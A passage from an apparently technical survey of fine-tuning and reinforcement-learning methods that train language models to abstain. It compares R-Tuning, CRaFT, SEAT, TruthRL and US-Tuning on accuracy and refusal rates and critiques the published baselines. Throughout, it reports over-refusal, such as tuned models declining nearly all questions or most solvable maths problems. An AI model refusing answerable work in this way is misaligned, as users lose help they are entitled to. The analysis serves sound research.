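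To encourage this, they also train on invented people. They write several versions of the facts about each person and train a separate knowledge adapter on each version. For Avery Linwood, one adapter might store only the year of birth and another only the birthplace. The prompt is the same, but the correct biography depends on which adapter is attached. The skill adapter can do well on all the versions only by using what the attached adapter has stored.

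For Llama 3 8B, the main results were as follows.

| Method | Correct claims in biographies (%) | Claims per biography | Correct claims on medical terms (%) | Short questions correct, PopQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 32.7 | 20.8 | 69.9 | 46.4 |
| Standard fine-tuning on familiar examples only | 41.2 | 15.4 | 65.9 | 45.3 |
| Prereq-Tune | 45.3 | 16.0 | 74.4 | 47.9 |

By these averages, a biography from the model with standard fine-tuning contained about 6.8 correct claims and 14.0 wrong ones, while one from the Prereq-Tune model contained about 7.2 correct claims and 8.8 wrong ones. Unlike Recall Rewrite, Prereq-Tune reduced errors without losing correct claims. The second row shows a cruder filter, which drops whole examples about unfamiliar subjects instead of single claims. This filter helped with biographies but did worse than standard fine-tuning on medical terms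 and short questions.

Prereq-Tune trained only on invented subjects for biographies and medical terms. Standard fine-tuning on the same invented biographies reduced accuracy on real people to 15.4%, so the first step was essential. The gain on short questions was only 1.5 points, which suggests that the method helps most when a model can choose what to include. A version that also teaches the model to say "I don't know" did only slightly better than standard abstention training. Its rate of wrongly declined questions was 33.6%, compared with 35.5%.

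Liu and colleagues also tested faithfulness to parametric knowledge more directly than the other studies. They trained two new knowledge adapters on contradictory facts about invented people who were not in the skill adapter's training data. For example, Mira Telka was an astrophysicist in the first adapter's data and an architect in the second's. With the first adapter attached, 94.8% of the model's answers matched the first version of the facts. With the second attached, 95.4% matched the second version. With neither attached, only 15.5% matched the first version and 5.2% the second, similar to the rates for a model that had never been trained on invented data.

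Both versions are fictional, so factual accuracy cannot explain this result. The model's answers followed the facts stored in its weights. But the adapters had learned those facts from repeated paraphrases, and each question was short and could be answered from the attached adapter. Knowledge from pre-training is much patchier, and more than half of the claims in the biographies of real people written with the method were still wrong.

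## Training models to say they do not know in general question answering

Knowledge-aligned fine-tuning removes unknown facts from the training answers. Other methods train a model to respond to some questions with "I don't know". This training usually reduces wrong answers, either because the model learns to recognise which questions it cannot answer or because it declines more questions of every kind.

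### R-Tuning

Zhang and colleagues prepared the training data for R-Tuning in three steps:

1. The base model answers each training question once.
2. The researchers compare its answer with the reference answer.
3. They add "I am sure" to the training example if the two match, and "I am unsure" if they do not.

They then fine-tune the base model on the marked examples. Every example keeps its correct answer, so the model still trains on facts it does not know. If the model could not say where Blaine Willenborg was born, for instance, the example would contain "Miami" followed by "I am unsure". A second version replaces the answer to each question the model got wrong with an expression such as "It is not known".

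Zhang and colleagues used ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They trained on half of the subjects in each set and tested on questions from both halves. The table gives the average precision of LLaMA 13B.

| Test questions | R-Tuning (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same subjects | 94.4 | 94.0 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 77.3 | 64.1 |
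| MMLU, same subjects | 68.9 | 51.9 |
| MMLU, new subjects | 77.4 | 67.4 |

Only this model showed large gains. For two smaller models, the methods were within 3.5 points of each other, and ordinary fine-tuning did better in two of eight comparisons.

Average precision measures how well a model ranks its answers, not which questions it declines. For the second version, Zhang and colleagues also report the share of questions the tuned model answers, $a$, and the base model's accuracy on those questions, $b_a$, and on all questions, $b$. If a question counts as known when the base model got it right, the shares of known and unknown questions that the tuned model declines are

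$$1 - \frac{a\,b_a}{b} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - \frac{a\,(1-b_a)}{1-b}$$

The next table gives these shares, along with the wrong and correct answers as percentages of all questions.

| Model and test questions | Known declined | Unknown declined | Wrong: ordinary → R-Tuning | Correct: ordinary → R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, ParaRel, same subjects | 17 | 84 | 33 → 6 | 67 → 38 |
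| LLaMA 13B, ParaRel, new subjects | 40 | 86 | 58 → 7 | 42 → 23 |
| LLaMA 13B, MMLU, same subjects | 43 | 68 | 57 → 18 | 43 → 24 |
| LLaMA 13B, MMLU, new subjects | 37 | 65 | 49 → 16 | 51 → 33 |
| OpenLLaMA 3B, MMLU, same subjects | 95 | 94 | 79 → 5 | 21 → 1 |

LLaMA 13B learned to recognise questions it could not answer, even on new subjects, but it also lost more than a third of its correct answers. OpenLLaMA 3B gave the fewest wrong answers in the table because it declined to answer almost every question. Its 21% accuracy was below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it had little knowledge to lose.

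R-Tuning also made LLaMA 13B refuse 96% of questions with false premises and 98% of questions about invented concepts, compared with 6% and 2% after ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks. But both test sets contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

### Training in *Alignment for Honesty*

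Yang and colleagues started from Llama 2 Chat 13B, which already followed instructions, and asked it each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions ten times. Their simplest method trains the model to give one of its own correct answers if it produced any, and otherwise to apologize for not being able to answer. A second method adds the model's confidence to the training answer, in words or as a percentage, based on how many of the ten answers were correct. A third uses all ten answers as separate training examples and replaces each wrong one with a refusal, so a question answered correctly nine times produces nine examples with correct answers and one with a refusal.

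The table shows prudence (the share of still-unknown questions the model declines to answer), over-conservativeness (the share of known questions it declines) and accuracy. The second group of columns shows results on a subset of Natural Questions not used in training.

| Method | TriviaQA: prudence | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy | Natural Questions: prudence | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy |
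|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 73.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 49.6 |
| Prompt that allows refusal | 33.8 | 12.5 | 64.7 | 19.8 | 5.0 | 46.9 |
| One correct answer in ten | 47.7 | 9.9 | 71.3 | 31.0 | 9.8 | 47.5 |
| Confidence in words | 58.9 | 10.7 | 73.3 | 51.1 | 13.6 | 49.5 |
| All ten answers | 67.7 | 15.9 | 68.9 | 64.7 | 24.4 | 44.3 |

All the trained models declined unknown questions much more often than known ones. Training models to express their confidence in words seems to give the best balance, although the accuracy figures do not reflect all of the drawbacks. A response counts as correct if it contains the right answer, even when the model also says that it does not know.

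Yang and colleagues also used the two sets of questions described earlier, one about scientific papers from 2023 and one that the model could probably answer. After being trained to state its confidence as a percentage, the model declined to answer 87.3% of the first set and 5.1% of the second. This is strong evidence that the model refuses selectively, but questions about recent papers are easier to tell apart from questions about familiar general knowledge than two similar trivia questions are from each other.

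### Why such training causes over-refusal

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, cite an experiment in which training on "I don't know" answers lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 45% to 29%. They blame the drop on two conflicts in the training data.

The first, "static conflict", arises when similar questions get different labels. Suppose a model can correctly name the capital of one district of Belize but not that of the neighbouring district. The training data then pairs the first question with its answer and the second with "I don't know". Because the model represents the two questions almost identically, it may learn to say "I don't know" to both.

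The second, "dynamic conflict", arises because fine-tuning changes what a model can answer, so some of the "I don't know" labels, which reflect the original model, become out of date. Zhu and colleagues trained a model briefly on questions it already answered well, without teaching it new facts. On MMLU, where correctness is the probability of the correct letter, correctness rose on 69% of the questions where it had been below 0.5, though this counts even tiny rises. On TriviaQA, where correctness is the share of ten answers that are right, it rose on only 12–23%, so this conflict is probably less important for open-ended questions.

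Their remedy, CRaFT, selects the training questions more carefully:

1. Ask each question ten times and record the share of correct answers and how similar the answers are to one another. The similarity measures certainty. (For multiple-choice questions, both measures come from the probabilities of the options.)
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the questions it answers most correctly and certainly, then ask all the questions again.
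3. Discard unknown questions whose correctness did not fall in step 2.
4. Keep the known questions with the most certain answers and the unknown ones with the least certain, and label the latter "I don't know".
5. Fine-tune the original model on the result.

Step 4 leaves out many questions that the model answers wrongly but consistently, so it does little to teach the model to withhold those answers. The training therefore improves factual accuracy less, but it is consistent with keeping the model's answers faithful to its parametric knowledge.

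To compare methods, Zhu and colleagues use a score that simplifies to

$$\text{THS} = P_c - P_w\,\frac{P_c^0}{P_w^0}$$

where $P_c$ and $P_w$ are the percentages of correct and wrong answers after training, and $P_c^0$ and $P_w^0$ are those before. If the original model declined questions at random, both percentages would shrink by the same proportion and the score would be zero. Any score above zero therefore means more than indiscriminate refusal. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B Instruct after training on TriviaQA.

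| Method | TriviaQA: correct | Wrong | THS | Natural Questions: correct | Wrong | THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8 | 33.2 | 0 | 40.3 | 59.7 | 0 |
| Prompt that allows refusal | 53.9 | 20.8 | 12.0 | 31.1 | 38.6 | 5.0 |
| Labels based on correctness only | 45.4 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 17.2 | 25.6 | −0.1 |
| CRaFT | 43.5 | 10.9 | 21.5 | 19.0 | 27.5 | 0.4 |

On TriviaQA, CRaFT was clearly selective. On Natural Questions, it did barely better than the original model would have by declining just over half the questions at random, and a simple prompt worked better. This is partly because fine-tuning on TriviaQA made the model worse at answering other questions. Even without any "I don't know" labels, this fine-tuning lowered correct answers on Natural Questions to 21.0%.

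In seven of eight comparisons across two models and four question sets, training with CRaFT led to fewer correct answers and fewer wrong answers than training with the simpler method. CRaFT therefore improves the choice of which questions to refuse but does not make refusals less frequent, although Zhu and colleagues present it as a way to reduce over-refusal. Both methods used four "I don't know" training examples for every ordinary answer, which probably encouraged refusal in general.

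The order of training can also matter. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) combined CRaFT with training to refuse harmful requests. Doing the safety training first substantially reduced correct answers, while doing CRaFT first preserved them.

### How later fine-tuning erases abstention

A model that has learned to admit ignorance can stop doing so when developers fine-tune it on new facts. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 8B Instruct whose death Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025. Pope Francis's death was too recent for the model to know about, and it replied that it had no information about this. After ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated invented facts, it answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy."

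They fine-tuned this model and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on three sets of new facts, two invented and one from recent news. They then asked both models questions that neither could answer, and people judged whether the responses acknowledged this. The table gives the range over the three sets.

| Fine-tuning method | Llama 3: admits ignorance (%) | Qwen 2.5: admits ignorance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all weights | 0 | 0 |
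| R-Tuning | 0–2 | 5–19 |
| Mixing in other data (experience replay) | 49–81 | 64–78 |
| SEAT | 95–98 | 99–100 |

This supports Schulman's explanation that training a model on unfamiliar answers teaches it to answer without knowing. The experiments by Kaplan and colleagues could not test that explanation.

SEAT combines two measures. It freezes a random 80% of the weights, which limits how much the model can change. It also copies each training example and replaces the name of its subject with an invented one. On the copies, a penalty keeps the tuned model's predictions close to the original model's:

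$$L_{\text{SEAT}} = L_{\text{FT}} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\Big[\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{base}}(y \mid \tilde{x})\,\big\|\,p_{\text{SEAT}}(y \mid \tilde{x})\big)\Big]$$

Here $L_{\text{FT}}$ is the ordinary loss on the new facts, $\tilde{x}$ is an example with an altered name, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The original model usually abstains when asked about an invented name, so the penalty preserves this behaviour while the model learns about the real subject. SEAT needs no separate set of refusals, but it depends on the original model already abstaining well.

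For Llama 3 and one of the invented sets, altering names alone preserved 63.0% of admissions of ignorance, freezing weights alone preserved 80.6%, and doing both preserved 95.4%. The models still learned at least 98% of the new facts. Shen and colleagues also checked for over-refusal by asking factual questions, and the models recalled 99.1% of the answers. A general tendency to refuse therefore cannot explain the result, but these questions apparently covered common knowledge, so they are a weak test of how the models handle half-remembered facts.

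### Rewards for abstaining

Supervised methods need a label for every question before training begins. Reinforcement learning instead scores the answers a model gives as it learns, so the training signal can follow changes in its knowledge. Let $r_c$, $r_a$ and $r_w$ be the rewards for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer. By the same arithmetic as for test scores, a model with a probability $p$ of being right does better to answer when

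$$p > \frac{r_a - r_w}{r_c - r_w}$$

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be correct. Under a binary reward, which gives −1 for abstaining as well as for a wrong answer, guessing is better whenever it has any chance of being correct. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with different rewards for abstention and tested it with retrieved passages on CRAG, a set of factual questions.

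| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (two-way reward) | 0% | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 (TruthRL) | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

The model's behavior roughly matched these incentives. When the threshold rose from 50% to 75%, correct answers fell by 6.1 points and wrong answers by 3.6 points. About 63% of the lost answers would have been right, which is consistent with a confidence between 50% and 75%. This is an approximation because each row is a separately trained model.

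Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but they judge it by correct answers minus wrong ones, which also gives abstentions 0. If each abstention earned half a point in the test, the last row would score highest, at 51.6 against 49.2. The right reward depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found, across several models and datasets, that the abstention reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

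The training method used by Wei and colleagues collects several responses to the same question and compares each reward with the group average:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more likely. Under the three-way reward, an abstention earns 0, so its $\hat{A}_i$ is positive whenever the group contains more wrong answers than correct ones. A group discourages abstention only if correct answers outnumber wrong ones, although Wei and colleagues describe any group with a correct answer as doing so.

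*KARL* (2026) describes a risk of this arrangement. The model learns about abstaining mostly from groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and these groups always push it towards abstention. Once it abstains every time on a question, all the rewards are equal and it stops learning from that question. It then has no chance to discover an answer it could have recalled.

A reward also works only if the model has some usable estimate of $p$. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this point about a rule that gives $1-\tau$ for a correct answer, $-\tau$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, where $\tau$ is an adjustable threshold. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when $p > \tau$. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B has a confidence signal that predicts when it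 abstains. When given no threshold, the model tended to abstain if its confidence fell below 38.6%. It responded imperfectly to stated thresholds, since a one-percentage-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold.

### TruthRL without retrieved passages

TruthRL's best-known result, a fall in wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, comes from tests with retrieved passages. The next table gives results without retrieved passages, averaged over CRAG and three question sets not used in training.

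| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: correct | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen 2.5 7B: correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 | 21.3 | 78.7 | 0 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 |
| Two-way reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

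With TruthRL, Llama gave far fewer wrong answers than with prompting alone and only about one percentage point fewer correct ones. This comparison understates how many correct answers Llama lost by learning to decline, because reinforcement learning also improved its answers. Compared with training on the two-way reward, TruthRL reduced wrong answers by 42.8 points and correct ones by 5.7. About 88% of the answers Llama gave up would have been wrong, compared with 63% if it had declined at random. For Qwen, the figures are 85% and 71%. Both models became better at recognising questions they could not answer, but more of Qwen's improvement came from refusing often.

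The two kinds of training generalised differently to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama originally solved 83.0% of the problems. After R-Tuning on factual questions, it declined 91.3% and solved 2.4%. After TruthRL, it declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%. Supervised training with R-Tuning had taught the model to refuse whether or not it could solve the problem.

Wei and colleagues also tried adding a +1 reward for abstaining on questions that the original model had failed all 256 times. In tests with passages, this lowered the average difference between correct and wrong answers from 25.6 to 23.2. They suggest that the labels became outdated as the model's knowledge changed, a problem Zhu and colleagues call dynamic conflict.

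### When reasoning training reduces abstention

Most reinforcement learning for reasoning uses problems that have a definite answer and rewards the model only for correct answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how this training affects models on over 35,000 questions that they should not answer directly. One question gives a drug dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog without stating the dog's weight. Others have false premises, no known answer or an answer that has changed since pre-training.

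The reasoning models DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. They abstained less even on mathematics and science questions. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Its written reasoning often included doubts that its final answer omitted. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem is unsolvable but do not report this in their answers.

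Both of these reasoning models learned by imitating written reasoning, so their results do not show what reinforcement learning does. Tülu 3 provides better evidence because its developers released a version from each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly increased abstention, but abstention fell after reinforcement learning on mathematics and instruction-following. This decline is not inevitable, since gpt-5-thinking-mini, a later reasoning model, abstained on about half of the SimpleQA questions.

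In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on competition mathematics. One of them, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, such as ones that lacked essential information, and gave a reward of 1 for refusing those.

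| Model | Unanswerable word problems refused (%) | Unanswerable factual questions refused (%) | School mathematics solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 |

The arrows compare training without and with the unanswerable problems. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, and not only in mathematics. In mathematics, the models did only slightly worse on solvable problems, which supports the view that they refuse selectively. The factual test has no such check, because it used the 1,032 unanswerable questions from SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located, but not its 2,337 answerable ones. A refusal rate of 99% could therefore come from recognising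 unanswerable questions or from refusing almost any factual question.

The reward itself can also encourage general refusal. Suppose a share $q$ of the training problems is unanswerable and the model cannot tell which ones. Refusing then earns $q$ on average, while answering earns $(1-q)p$, where $p$ is the chance of solving an answerable problem. Refusing pays when

$$p < \frac{q}{1-q}$$

When 10% of problems are unanswerable, this threshold is 11%, so a model has reason to refuse only problems it would almost certainly fail. At 50%, the threshold rises to 100%, and a model that cannot tell solvable problems from unanswerable ones should refuse everything. In the experiments, raising the share of unanswerable problems from zero to 50% lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's average accuracy on solvable problems from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%.

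Recognising an unanswerable question is also different from recognising a gap in one's own knowledge. Nobody can work out the weight of an unidentified dog, whereas a question about a person's birthday has a definite answer even if the model doesn't know it. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which describes one of the models in the Minecraft tests, uses a reward that treats the two cases differently. On an answerable question, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. On an unanswerable question, refusing scores 0.3, or 1 if the model also explains correctly what is missing. This discourages over-refusal, but a model that recognises a question as answerable and doesn't know the answer scores higher by making one up than by saying "I don't know".

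## Tuning on insufficient contexts and testing on general questions

The methods in the last section mostly train models to abstain on questions without a context. US-Tuning (uncertainty-sensitive tuning) instead trains a model on questions whose passage may or may not contain the answer. Li and colleagues, who developed the method, then test whether the model also becomes more reliable when it has no passage. They first posted the work in June 2024 and published it in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2025.

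US-Tuning has two stages. The first trains the model to label contexts as sufficient or insufficient, which makes it worse at answering ordinary questions. The second restores that ability by training the model to follow extra instructions while it answers.

### Stage one: labelling contexts

Each training example in stage one contains a question and a context, and the only permitted outputs are "Sufficient" and "Insufficient". Li and colleagues took 646 examples from ASQA and made the insufficient contexts as they had for their test. Each question $q_i$ appears once with its own context $c_i$ and once with an insufficient one, $c'_i$. Supervised fine-tuning on such pairs minimises

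$$L = -\sum_i \Big[\log P(\text{Sufficient} \mid q_i, c_i) + \log P(\text{Insufficient} \mid q_i, c'_i)\Big]$$

Each question appears with both labels, so the question alone gives no clue to the right one. A model that ignored the passage and considered only whether it could answer from memory could do no better than give each label a probability of 50%, for an average loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ per example. To improve on that, it has to compare the question with the passage. Stage one therefore gives the model no direct practice in judging its own parametric knowledge. Any improvement in that judgement on general questions would have to come from a mechanism that the model also uses to judge whether a passage is sufficient.

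Llama 2 7B did learn to label contexts. When it had to answer and then add a tag, it tagged 84.0% of the unknown questions as insufficient after tuning, up from 29.5%. Its accuracy on the known questions fell only slightly, from 85.2% to 81.3%.

The results were worse when the model had to either answer or reply "Not Provided". It declined 84.4% of the unknown questions, up from 58.3%, even though the training answers never included that phrase. But it correctly answered only 52.4% of the known questions, down from 79.3%. F1, the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, fell from 67.2% to 64.6%.

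A rough calculation suggests that the model simply refused more. Before tuning, it declined 12.2% of the known questions and answered 8.5% wrongly. If the share of wrong answers stayed the same, the model declined about 39% of the known questions after stage one. The gap between its refusal rates on unknown and known questions would then have been

$$58.3 - 12.2 = 46.1 \quad \text{before}, \qquad 84.4 - 39.1 = 45.3 \quad \text{after}$$

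If this assumption holds, the model became much better at labelling contexts but no better at choosing which questions to decline. Li and colleagues describe the model as oversensitive to unknown questions and suspect that training on such questions also makes a model less attentive to the other instructions in its prompt.

### Stage two: instructions the model has to obey

Li and colleagues tried to repair the model by training it on ordinary questions again, using HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from the supplied passages. Accuracy on known questions recovered to 77.0%, but the model declined to answer only 20.9% of the unknown ones, far fewer than before any tuning.

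Stage two also uses HotpotQA, but changes the prompts based on a distinction between "causal" and "non-causal" instructions. A causal instruction, such as a word limit or a required tense, always affects the response, while a non-causal one may leave it unchanged. The paper's example of a non-causal instruction is to give a reference if the input includes a file name. When there is no file name, the model produces the same text whether it follows or ignores the instruction, so training may teach it to ignore the instruction.

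Li and colleagues build the data for stage two as follows:

1. GPT-4 proposes instructions that are certain to change the response, and the researchers pick the 28 best by hand.
2. They add one of these at random to the prompt for each of 300 HotpotQA questions.
3. GPT-4 answers, then checks whether the answer obeys every instruction. If not, it tries again until it finds nothing to correct.
4. The researchers fine-tune the stage-one model on the recorded conversations, including the checks.

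They write the whole process as

$$a = R\big(G(i_{\text{task}} + i_{\text{causal}},\, q,\, c)\big)$$

where $G$ generates an answer from the task instructions $i_{\text{task}}$, the added instruction $i_{\text{causal}}$, the question and the context, and $R$ is the loop that checks and regenerates it. The method is cheap. The two stages use fewer than 1,000 source examples, and one consumer graphics card is enough for the training, which uses LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights.

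The next table compares the versions of Llama 2 7B with one another and with GPT-4. The last two columns come from the variant with tags.

| Model | Known answered correctly (%) | Unknown declined (%) | F1 (%) | Known tagged "Sufficient" (%) | Unknown tagged "Insufficient" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, untuned | 79.3 | 58.3 | 67.2 | 85.2 | 29.5 |
| After stage one | 52.4 | 84.4 | 64.6 | 81.3 | 84.0 |
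| After stage one and ordinary HotpotQA tuning | 77.0 | 20.9 | 32.8 | 87.1 | 66.7 |
| After both stages of US-Tuning | 79.7 | 93.0 | 85.8 | 88.0 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4 | 79.6 | 83.6 | 81.6 | 88.9 | 78.3 |

On this test, Llama 2 gave no fewer correct answers after US-Tuning. It also became more selective about which questions it refused, and a general tendency to refuse cannot explain that change. Even if it had refused every known question that it failed to answer correctly, the gap between its refusal rates on unknown and known questions would be 93.0 − 20.3 = 72.7 points, compared with 46.1 before tuning.

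The comparison with GPT-4 is less impressive. The abstract of the 2024 version reports a 9.4% increase over GPT-4 "in overall performance", but 9.4 points is the difference on unknown questions alone. The difference in F1 is 4.2 points. US-Tuning also had the advantage of training on other questions from the same dataset as the test, with insufficient contexts made in the same way. GPT-4 did not have this training.

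### Why ordinary tuning removed the refusals

The fall to 20.9% is the most informative result in the table. HotpotQA supplies passages that contain the answer, so ordinary tuning on it trains the model to always answer. An instruction to reply "Not Provided" when the context is insufficient would never change a training answer. The instruction is therefore non-causal in this dataset, in Li and colleagues' terms, and a model can learn to ignore it without doing worse in training. Shen and colleagues saw a similar loss without contexts, where fine-tuning on unrelated new facts stopped models from responding that they did not know an answer.

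The tags suggest that the model had not lost the ability to detect an insufficient context. It tagged 66.7% of the unknown questions correctly after ordinary tuning and 66.0% after stage two, a difference that could easily be due to chance because this variant has only 646 test items. Yet the model declined about a fifth of the unknown questions after ordinary tuning and nearly all of them after stage two. This probably means that it could recognise missing information about equally well at both points, but consistently acted on it when the prompt told it to only after stage two.

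The tags probably understate what the model can detect, which weakens that reading. After US-Tuning, the model declined 93.0% of the unknown questions but tagged only 66.0% as insufficient. If the tags captured everything it could detect, it would have declined many questions without detecting that the context was insufficient, yet it still answered 79.7% of the known questions correctly. The model has to write an answer before the tag, which may make it less likely to tag the context as insufficient. The similar tag scores are therefore good evidence that ordinary tuning did not erase the model's ability to recognize insufficient contexts, but a poor measure of how strong that ability was.

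Besides adding instructions, stage two trains the model to imitate GPT-4's wording and the way it checks a response against the prompt. Imitating either could make the model more careful about "Not Provided". The comparison with ordinary tuning shows that the combined changes work, but not that the distinction between causal and non-causal instructions is the reason.

### What the tuning costs elsewhere

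Llama 2 kept its correct answers on ASQA after US-Tuning, but Gemma 3 12B, a stronger model whose high starting score left more room for a decline, did not. Its accuracy on known questions fell from 94.2% to 84.7%, a loss of about 315 correct answers on 3,320 questions.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the context is insufficient. Untuned, Gemma 3 12B declined 57.4% of the unknown questions, so tuning could improve that figure by at most 42.6 points. If $u$ is the share of questions with an insufficient context, the tuned model can give more correct responses overall only if

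$$42.6\,u > 9.5\,(1-u), \quad \text{or} \quad u > 18\%$$

This is the most favourable case because it assumes the tuned model declines every unknown question. Joren and colleagues found shares of 23% to 55% in the question sets they examined, so tuning could help there. In a system with better search, where nearly every question comes with a useful passage, tuning would do more harm than good. The calculation treats a wrong answer and an unnecessary refusal as equally bad. A user who minds wrong answers more would find tuning worthwhile at a lower share.

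The loss was larger on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, where the score fell from 88.7% to 71.8%.

Later work gives a reason to expect weaker results outside ASQA. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, compared ways of judging whether a context is sufficient, using four datasets in which people had labelled the questions as answerable or not. Their own method leaves the model's weights unchanged. It calculates the average internal activations for contexts that contain the answer and subtracts the average for those that do not:

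$$v = \bar h_{\text{sufficient}} - \bar h_{\text{insufficient}}$$

The method scores a new context by where its activations lie along the direction $v$, and the model abstains if the score is low. For Qwen 2.5 7B, this made the right decision 83% of the time on the dataset used to calculate $v$, and accuracy fell by less than 3 points on average on other datasets. When Luo and colleagues instead trained the same judgement into LoRA weights, accuracy fell by 22 points on another dataset. On that dataset, the trained model did worse than a model that they simply asked whether its context was sufficient.

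Stage one of US-Tuning trains this same judgement with LoRA. Stage two may make it more robust, but the 93.0% refusal rate on ASQA is probably close to the best case. The comparison suggests that models already represent whether a context is sufficient in a fairly general form, and that fine-tuning on a single dataset can replace this representation with cues that work only on that dataset.

### The baseline in the transfer test

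Li and colleagues report average precision on three datasets to support their claim about general question answering. US-Tuning scored 54.68% on ParaRel, 48.94% on MMLU and 82.48% on HaluEval, compared with 43.38%, 38.56% and 76.22% for a baseline they label "Vanilla Llama2". Taken at face value, these are gains of 11.3, 10.4 and 6.3 percentage points.

The US-Tuning model had another advantage because, according to an appendix, the researchers first trained it on ParaRel and MMLU training data. If the baseline were Llama 2 as released, that extra training alone could explain the gains. But the baseline's three scores match, to two decimal places, those that Zhang and colleagues published for a different model in their work on R-Tuning.

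| Test | Baseline score (%) | What that figure measures in R-Tuning's tables | Average precision of the R-Tuning paper's baseline (%) | US-Tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 43.38 | Accuracy on new subjects | 78.08 | 54.68 |
| MMLU | 38.56 | Accuracy on new subjects | 66.38 | 48.94 |
| HaluEval | 76.22 | Average precision | 76.22 | 82.48 |

The baseline in Zhang and colleagues' tables is the original LLaMA 7B, the predecessor of Llama 2. They call it "vanilla" because they fine-tuned it in the ordinary way, on all the training questions with their true answers. It therefore seems to have been trained on ParaRel and MMLU too, so a lack of such training does not explain its lower scores. However, it appears to be an older model that its developers had not tuned for chat, and other researchers trained it with different settings.

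The second problem is that the comparison may mix two measures. The baseline figures for ParaRel and MMLU are accuracy, the share of all questions the model answered correctly. The US-Tuning scores are labeled average precision, which measures ranking and can be much higher for the same model. Zhang and colleagues list the baseline's average precision separately, as 78.08% on ParaRel and 66.38% on MMLU. If the US-Tuning scores are average precision, the tuned model did worse than the baseline by 23 and 17 points. If they are accuracy, it did better by about 11 and 10 points, but the newer base model could be responsible. In the R-Tuning experiments, going from the 7-billion to the 13-billion version of LLaMA raised accuracy on the same MMLU questions from 38.56% to 51.19%, more than the gain attributed to US-Tuning.

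R-Tuning's published results do not provide a usable comparison either. With LLaMA 7B, the version that replaces unknown answers with an expression of ignorance reached 69.54% accuracy on ParaRel and 55.56% on MMLU, but only on the questions it answered, which were 28% and 13% of the total, respectively.

HaluEval is the only case where both scores are probably average precision. The improvement may be real, since 82.48% is also higher than R-Tuning's scores with LLaMA 7B (77.17%) and LLaMA 13B (80.36%), but the comparison still involves different base models. HaluEval is also not general question answering in the format that Zhang and colleagues used. Their sample question, about which of two tennis players won more Grand Slam titles, comes with a passage about one of the players. Tuning a model to read passages more carefully could raise its score without making it more faithful to its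 parametric knowledge.

A fair test would compare Llama 2 with and without US-Tuning, training both versions on the same additional data and reporting accuracy and average precision for each. None of the three published comparisons does this, so they do not establish whether the claim is true.

### Known and unknown questions in MMLU

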